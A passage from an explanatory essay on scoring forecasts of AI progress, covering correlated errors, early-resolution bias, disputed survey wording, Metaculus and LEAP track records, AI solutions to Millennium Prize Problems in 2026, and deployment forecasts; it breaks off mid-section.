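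A good record in sports also contains few confident forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the football market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than that of always forecasting 50%, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat that baseline by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. Many of those questions allow forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster's sports probabilities all lie between 30% and 70%, they can't be used to check whether the forecaster is well calibrated at 97%.

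Much of what decides a close game is luck that nobody could know in advance. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could perhaps answer whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, a 70% forecast on that question would mostly reflect the forecaster's ignorance. The same ignorance would affect their answers to many other AI questions, whereas a lucky bounce affects one game.

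### A trend that broke in 2026

Because similar cases are scarce, forecasters often use the past few years of AI progress as the reference class. Pretraining loss shows how this can fail. It measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) before developers train it further for particular tasks. This loss, also called log-perplexity, is in effect the model's average logarithmic score, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published its figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training.

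*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old pace but takes less than eight months at the new one.

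Even the old trend depended on which model one started from. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster would have expected slow improvement if they started from GPT-3.5, but almost none if they started from GPT-4.

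The size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend. Toby Ord suggested the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact, though thezvi doubts it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

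Other measures of progress changed trend at other times or not at all. Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Part of the reason may be that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models.

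Whether and when the trend has broken also depends on which companies' models and which measure the forecaster includes in the reference class. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), progress on Epoch AI's index became about twice as fast in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but not until late 2025 for Anthropic's.

Explanations of the 2026 break matter for the same reason. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast pace is partly a catch-up and may not last. But if AI's help with research caused the break, the pace may rise further. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing power, and automation only in part. Most of the evidence so far is consistent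 with a catch-up, but a few months of data can't show how long it will last.

### Forty questions can be worth two

Surprises like this one affect many milestones together. The effective number of questions measures how much that reduces the evidence. Let each forecast's error be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability. If $n$ errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $r$ between pairs, the variance of their mean is

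$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

With independent questions, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The set is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent questions. This has the same form as the earlier formula for forecasters who share information. The table gives the result for two sets of questions.

| Average correlation | 40 questions are worth | 400 questions are worth |
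|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the observed frequency for 40 forecasts of 70% would be about 33 percentage points, compared with 7 if the questions were independent. Adding 360 more questions would barely reduce this error, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 64 questions in Metaculus's review of its AI record would be equivalent to only about nine independent ones.

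A simple case produces a correlation of about 0.5 between milestone outcomes. Suppose AI progress over the next two years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of 40 milestones has an 85% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. A forecaster who doesn't know how fast progress will be correctly gives each milestone 50%. But about 34 of them will happen if progress is fast and about 6 if it is slow, so this perfectly calibrated forecaster will look badly wrong either way. Forty more such questions about the same two years would give the same misleading result.

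Such a set of questions can also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster who bases every political forecast on a guess about who will win an upcoming election. If the guess is right, the forecaster will probably top the rankings. In the AI example, someone who bets on fast progress and says 85% every time gets a Brier score of 0.13 if progress is fast and 0.62 if it is slow. The honest forecaster gets 0.25 in both cases. The gambler's expected score is worse (0.37), but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

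Correlated forecast errors are less of a problem in sports because every win for one team is a loss for another. If a team is much stronger than forecasters expected, its opponents lose more often, so the league as a whole can't win more games than expected. AI benchmark scores, however, can all rise together. Epoch AI notes that scores on all five benchmarks in a survey of forecasts for AI progress during 2025 were fairly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, those five questions would provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

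Estimating $r$ well requires many periods of AI progress, some faster and some slower than forecasters expected, but large public sets of AI forecasts have existed for only a few years. A reader can still ask whether one surprise, such as a sudden jump in pretraining, would change most of the answers in a set. If it would, the number of questions is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

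### Why early results exaggerate fast progress

A forecast of a basketball game resolves when the game ends. A forecast that AI will reach a milestone by the end of 2030 can resolve "yes" on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Someone who scores only the resolved questions in 2026 therefore counts the milestones that arrived early and misses those that will arrive later or never.

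Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, with the same risk every year. If the forecasts are exactly right, about 13 milestones will happen in 2026. A scorecard of resolved questions would then show 13 forecasts of 50% and 13 events, wrongly suggesting that the forecaster had badly underestimated AI.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check until all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions on all subjects, of which only 35 had deadlines after the data collection date. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast. Metaculus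 corrects for this in its public track record. The distortion can be much larger for AI, where many questions have distant deadlines.

The bias also affects the percentile check on date forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2035, forecasters can immediately record a low percentile on the LEAP experts' forecast, but nobody can record a percentile above 75 until after 2065. A cluster of low percentiles is good evidence that milestones are arriving early only if the check also counts the milestones that haven't arrived.

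One remedy is to drop every question whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that have already resolved. This removes the bias but can leave very little to score. In the example with 100 milestones, there would be nothing to score until 2031.

Lehmann prefers to collect forecasts for each intermediate year, so that one can score every question on what the forecaster expected by the present date. In the example, the forecaster gave each milestone a 13% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Across all 100 questions, that makes 13 expected events, which matches the 13 that occurred and correctly shows that the forecaster was well calibrated.

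If a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of being reached by the end of 2030, and no other figures, the scorer has to guess how that chance builds up over the five years. If the risk is the same every year, about 13 milestones should be reached by the end of 2026. If the forecaster expected the risk to grow steadily from zero, the figure should be about 3, and 13 would be a real sign that the forecaster underestimated AI. The guess matters because many AI forecasters expect progress to accelerate. It is much better to ask for yearly figures at the start.

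Early resolution can also spoil tests of AI forecasting systems. Researchers often test these systems on questions that have already resolved. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2036, the fact that it has already resolved implies that the answer is "yes", so a system could get it right without any skill at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way.

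By the time a five-year forecast resolves, the forecaster may also have abandoned the method behind it, and no way of scoring the forecast can fix that. For example, scoring the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast in 2030 will test a simulation that the group replaced in December 2025.

### Deciding what happened

A referee and a scoreboard settle who won a game, but a company, a benchmark operator or a panel of experts often determines whether an AI milestone has been reached, and any of them may change what it measures.

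The survey about 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high". The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the organizers had to void the question. Epoch AI doesn't suggest that OpenAI did this to avoid a "high" rating, but the question depended on a rating that OpenAI alone controlled.

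Other questions in the survey resolved, but on unreliable figures. The result for RE-Bench covers only five of its seven tasks. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Epoch AI revised the best score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error.

Measurement error can be larger than the differences forecasters argue about. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A question about whether any model had reached 16 hours by then could resolve "yes" or "no" without anyone knowing the true answer.

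People can also agree on a score but disagree about what it shows. METR's *Notes* describes a check of AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Forecasting benchmark scores is therefore different from forecasting useful software fixes, even for the same problems.

### The disputed LEAP question

Survey wording can make even the forecast ambiguous. An early version of LEAP's report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The forum user titotal showed that the survey had instead asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of recent progress.

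These questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% would if it wasn't. The expected share of panelists who choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That, rather than 23%, is the best answer under squared error, which LEAP used to score the question. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert thinks most likely.

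A footnote in the report had described yet another question, about the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". Since the researchers had confused the versions, titotal thought many respondents probably had too. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted confusing them. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked.

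The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, corrected the wording of its report but defended asking forecasters how the panel will vote. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepted that this was a good reason to ask some questions of this kind, but wanted the survey to also ask directly for the probability of rapid progress. Asking both seems right, since the direct question shows what experts believe and the question about the panel can test their accuracy.

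The dispute concerned one of 18 questions, and titotal did not think it undermined the rest of the report. But LEAP's AGI question has a similar difficulty, because panelists must forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the panel will take five years to agree should answer 2050.

### How definitions move the dates

Forecasts of general AI vary widely partly because they are about different things. The table gives middle dates for several definitions.

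| What would have to happen | Whose forecast | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Respondents to the survey about 2025 | by 2030 |
| AI automates 99% of AI research and development | A simple model by Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | about 2032 |
| AI meets Metaculus's criteria for AGI | Metaculus community, early 2026 | about 2033 |
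| Machines outperform humans at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | LEAP experts, spring 2026, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Machines fully automate human labor | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The two forecasts by AI researchers come from the same survey, so the 69 years between them mostly reflect how the survey described the milestone. Forecasts also depend on who answers. Respondents to the survey about 2025 used nearly the same definition as the AI researchers who said 2047, but their median date was at least 17 years earlier. Many of them found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and most expected rapid progress. Comparing the first and last rows as forecasts of the same event would greatly overstate how much the forecasters disagree about AI itself.

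A more precise definition makes a question easier to resolve, but it can move the question away from what readers want to know. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* describes two definitions of AGI that OpenAI has used. Under the company's charter, AGI means AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people do. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly required systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. The profit figure is much easier to check, but profits depend on prices, competition and demand as well as on what the systems can do. So OpenAI could reach $100 billion with systems that fall well short of the charter's definition, or earn much less with systems that meet it.

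## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Several groups have scored forecasts of AI capability. On questions that resolved by mid-2023, forecasters showed no clear overall bias toward fast or slow progress, although they already underestimated benchmark scores. On questions about 2024 to 2026, most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone.

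Only part of this record tests calibration. Much of the rest shows just that AI reached some level of capability years before the median forecast date. That is weaker evidence about calibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates are too late half the time.

### Questions that resolved by mid-2023

Metaculus's review of its AI questions, mentioned earlier, was a reply to critics who had called the community's yes-or-no forecasts near chance. The critics had calculated a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Metaculus answered that this figure came from a small subset, and that the score over all 64 yes-or-no questions, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts, was 0.207.

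The review also covered 88 questions about dates and quantities, using the continuous ranked probability score. Lower is better in both columns.

| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 dates and quantities (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Version weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast without any information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

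A score of 0.207 is better than chance. A calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 29% or a 71% chance would expect about that score, while someone who gave coin flips the same probabilities would expect 0.29. But the community's score was only 0.043 better than that of a constant 50% forecast, which is about the same advantage as the football betting market's and a third of the 0.13 that professional forecasters achieved, mostly on geopolitical questions. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are inherently harder. It is unclear from the scores whether that explains the difference or whether people forecast AI less well.

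The staff drew a 50% interval around the observed frequency in each bin, and about half of the intervals contained the forecast probability, as expected if the forecasts were calibrated. Each bin had so few questions, however, that this is a weak check of calibration.

Metaculus extremizes the weighted version, which did better than the median on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on dates and quantities. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the review, explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on the quantities it forecast worst, and that extremizing had made the error worse.

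Prieto (2023) tested calibration more directly in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. In 2019 his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had commissioned 111 questions that looked between six months and more than six years ahead, with prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly. For each of these, Prieto took Metaculus's weighted aggregate forecast when the question closed and recorded the percentile at which the outcome fell. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress.

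Over all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread about evenly, as they would be for a calibrated forecaster. The picture changed when Prieto split the questions by subject:

| Subject | How outcomes compared with forecasts |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Faster progress than forecast |
| Computing power, such as chip performance per dollar | Slower than forecast |
| Number of new papers in various AI fields | Slower than forecast |
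| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly slower, but compatible with no bias |

Errors in opposite directions had canceled out. If benchmark results always fall in the upper half of the forecast distribution and computing results always fall in the lower half, the combined percentiles can look evenly spread even though both sets of forecasts are biased.

The overall test was also too weak to detect ranges that were moderately too narrow. Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares each percentile with the share of outcomes that fell below it. With 69 questions, the test rejects calibration at the usual 5% level only if the largest gap exceeds about 16 percentage points. A forecaster could therefore pass even if a quarter of outcomes fell below their 10th percentile.

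The forecasts of computing power and paper counts were probably overconfident as well as too optimistic. When Metaculus forecasts overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only one in five outcomes below the median would have fallen below the 10th percentile.

Some of these questions had little to do with AI capability. The computing questions partly concerned the 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is more relevant, and nearly all later evidence agrees with it. It is also older, because most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

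Prieto also looked at an earlier, smaller tournament, in which leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered 23 yes-or-no questions. He fitted a correction equivalent to the extremizing exponent $a$. The best fit was about 2, which suggests the forecasts were too cautious, but the 95% interval ran from 1 (no correction) to about 7.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The next large set of forecasts dates from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on near-term questions was correlated with particular views on long-term risks.

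Participants answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
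| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows concern benchmark scores, so they presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the actual scores fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions, and at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. All six are above the 50th percentile, so both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Only the superforecasters' percentiles would be unusual for a calibrated forecaster.

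If the three benchmark scores were independent, all three would land in the top fifth of a calibrated forecaster's distributions only one time in 125. If they always rose and fell together, this would happen one time in five. The scores are probably correlated, because the same few AI models tend to hold the records on all three benchmarks. These results are moderate evidence that the superforecasters were miscalibrated about AI, and weak evidence that the experts were.

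The olympiad result looks worse for both groups, but it is subject to early-resolution bias. Participants forecast the year AI would first win a gold medal, and the question resolved in 2025 only because AI won one early.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain the AI underestimates. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was \$4.50 and the experts' was \$3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI.

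These errors roughly balanced out across the 38 questions. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

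Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. However, the medians did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat one that predicted no change. Individual participants beat neither formula. The formulas were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

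In the tournament, near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consider catastrophe by 2100 clearly more or less likely than the least accurate quarter did. So accuracy gives no reason to trust the worried participants more or less than the unworried ones. This test is limited because each participant's overall score combines questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill in those areas may not carry over to AI risk.

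The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Benchmarks and task length since 2025

The same institute launched LEAP, its monthly expert survey, in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited people whom policymakers would likely consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same surveys. Participants also explain their reasoning, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

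For most quantities, the published figure is the median of the experts' own medians. Most of the capability questions have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2040, so for now researchers can mainly compare the medians with interim results. Eventually, they will also be able to check how often outcomes fall within the experts' 50% ranges.

Todd (2026) makes such a comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd is on the panel and mostly discusses his own forecasts, which were for faster progress than most. The table uses the panel's forecasts instead.

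| Measure | Panel's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts 75% and public 50% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | All groups on average well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

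FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score can only go up, so the 2030 result is already certain to be far above the median expert's forecast of 75%. Of the experts, 23% expected something close to this, with median forecasts of at least 90% for 2030. That 23% is a share of experts, not the probability of such a score.

Todd attributes part of his own error to thinking in percentage points. He notes that on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The panel's forecast of a rise from 40% at the end of 2025 to 75% at the end of 2030 implied that the odds of solving a problem would grow 4.5-fold in five years. The odds actually grew about 24-fold in nine months.

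On programming, the panel's average forecasts were less than half the actual score, and AI reached that score a year before the deadline. In both misses, the medians were much too low. This doesn't show whether the experts' ranges were too narrow, since a wide range can also have a median that is too low. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest survey's medians for the end of 2025 were nearly right on four of five benchmarks, so forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

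The Forecasting Research Institute collected the more recent forecasts of task length between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd writes that AI had already reached the level most people expected for the end of the year, but this was true only of the public's forecast of 3 hours. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were slightly higher than METR's result, though they may still turn out to be far too low.

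The median expert's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the roughly eight months after the survey opened implies a doubling time of about seven months. The AI Futures Project had just estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would have given 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert expected much slower progress than the recent trend. It was reasonable to allow for a return to a slower pace, but a single new model produced nearly all the growth that the median expert expected for the year.

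The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Medians for separate questions can be inconsistent because the median respondent may differ between questions, but the gap suggests that many experts did not derive both answers from one growth rate.

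AI may be progressing differently on real work than on benchmarks. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI released about its own use of AI. On real research tasks, the task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. LEAP's forecasts of METR's benchmark are no more accurate as a result, but someone who underestimated the benchmark could still have been right, or even too optimistic, about useful work.

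### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered \$1 million for each solution. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Estonian commentator Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. A few mathematicians coordinated the work but did not shape the mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had spent about a year on the problem, accuse OpenAI of learning about their work and racing to publish first, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*.

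On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof, written with Anthropic's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Port writes that Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and that the AI later found several surprising and crucial steps. The Mathlib Initiative, which checks proofs, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the result. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Yang–Mills problem in October. A group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross is examining the 1,147-page solution, the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука reports in *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026).

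#### The survey of AI researchers

AI researchers gave the slowest forecast. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey of these researchers four times, most recently in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One milestone was AI solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics "such as a Millennium Prize problem". VentureBeat reported that the 2023 estimate was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024, Todd writes, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, which was no earlier than the 2023 estimate despite a year of rapid AI progress.

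If AI Impacts averaged the respondents' curves in 2024 as it had in 2023, the averaged curve gave a 50% probability by 2054. In 2023, the averaged curve for machines that outperform humans at every task took about four years to reach 10% and 24 years to reach 50%. If the mathematics curve had a similar shape, it gave a solution within two years a probability below 10%. That is a large error, though on only one question.

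#### LEAP and the two-year rule

LEAP's experts were closer, though their question is harder to interpret. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers that 277 experts gave in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter giving 81% or more.

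According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, this question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute considers the problem solved. That requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also judge that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably not have been possible without it.

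Under these rules, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count as a "yes" by the end of 2027. None of the autumn 2026 solutions can meet that deadline, so the experts' 10% was too high, even though AI solved a Millennium problem well before 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, much higher than the median expert's forecasts.

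The forecast for 2030 may still come true, but only if a solution is published by the end of 2028 and the Clay Institute decides quickly after the two-year wait. The Poincaré conjecture took more than seven years from publication to award. A 20% forecast could therefore reflect considerable confidence in AI. For example, someone who saw a 40% chance of a solution in time, and a 50% chance that the Clay Institute would accept it by 2030, would forecast 20%.

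The experts' written explanations are more informative than their probabilities. Some experts gave low forecasts because of the two-year rule, and they may prove right about 2030. Others argued that systems like today's language models lacked the creativity for such problems or would need an entirely new design, but the events of 2026 went against them. Many of the experts with high forecasts pointed to rapid progress at the olympiad and on FrontierMath, and that progress later extended to research problems.

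If AI's role is confirmed and the Clay Institute accepts the solution by 2040, the 60% forecast for that year will have a Brier score of 0.16. This is better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would receive, so the forecast should not be counted as a failure. It would be a mistake to compare it with the researchers' 2054 as if both were predicted dates for the same event.

#### Other wordings

Metaculus has several questions on the subject, with different conditions. One of them, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median forecast of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% probability to a date before 2030. The Navier–Stokes solution could satisfy the conditions once a journal publishes the proof. The Riemann proof probably could not, because Alpöge shaped the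 strategy and the question requires the AI to operate independently.

In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa set a deadline of July 2025, and the median forecast among 73 forecasters was 1%. No AI solved one by that date, so the forecast counts as a success. The user isinlor (2020) asked whether the next Millennium problem to be solved will be solved by AI, and that forecast stood at 38% in November 2025.

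| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability or date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI can solve problems such as a Millennium problem | 50% by about 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one, and the Clay Institute accepts it | 10% by 2027 | Practically impossible |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Same | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Open |
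| Metaculus, independent AI | AI solves one on its own and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | 50% by December 2035 | Awaits publication |
| Metaculus, July 2025 deadline | AI solves one before the deadline | 1% | Did not happen |

The most striking miss was also the shortest-range forecast. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI produced a correct solution within months, so the event happened if the question required only that. If it required acceptance by the Clay Institute, even 5% was too high, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution.

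On that second reading, the forecast has a logarithmic score of 3.0, compared with 0.7 for someone who said 50%. Still, one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Some experts Astral Codex Ten consulted therefore doubt that AI forecasting has a special problem. They suggest that because AI capabilities rise together, the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 might all result from one large failure.

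That describes the mathematics misses well. The same improvement in mathematical reasoning probably lies behind the FrontierMath scores and the Millennium solutions, so the misses on them should not count as separate failures. But it is less convincing for the whole record. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the tournament that Prieto studied, again in the 2022 tournament, and again in LEAP's first surveys. Later forecasters had seen some of the earlier surprises, and most still expected slower progress than occurred.

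## How forecasts of AI deployment have turned out

Deployment forecasts cover how much people use AI, what they pay for it and what changes as a result. These forecasts have been both too low and too high. AI companies' revenue grew far faster than most people expected, while public concern about AI grew much less than expected.

### From capability to use

A capable system still has to be reliable enough for daily work and cheap enough to replace what people use now. Regulators have to allow it, and organizations have to want it and reorganize their work around it before the deadline. Someone also has to measure the result, because deployment questions usually resolve on a published statistic.

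Suppose the question is whether AI will handle at least half of the claims at large US insurers by the end of 2028, according to an industry survey. If $S_1$ to $S_6$ are the six steps in the table, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1)\,P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2)\cdots P(S_6\mid S_1,\dots,S_5)$$

The numbers are illustrative, and each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

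| Step | Forecaster's estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI can process claims as well as staff do | 90% | 90% |
| It is reliable enough on real claims | 90% | 80% |
| It costs less than staff | 90% | 80% |
| Regulators allow it | 90% | 80% |
| Insurers adopt it widely by the deadline | 90% | 60% |
| The survey records this use correctly | 90% | 90% |
| **All six** | **53%** | **25%** |

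This forecaster is exactly right about capability but gives the deployment milestone more than twice the correct probability. Most of the errors are only ten percentage points, but they compound when the probabilities are multiplied together.

The opposite mistake is to forget that the later probabilities assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI is already capable, reliable, cheap and legal, the chance that insurers adopt it widely may be 60%. Someone who pictures today's systems might say 20%, which would lower the overall forecast from 25% to 8%.

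Differences in AI use among people with similar jobs show how much the later steps matter. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of US workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used generative AI, but in most of these, fewer than half did. Estimates of how much AI could help with a person's work explained only about half of the variation in use.

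### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The same 421 people in the AI Digest survey mentioned earlier forecast both kinds of milestone for the end of 2025, so the two can be compared directly. The aggregate is the median of the forecasters' medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The last column of the table shows the expected change as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

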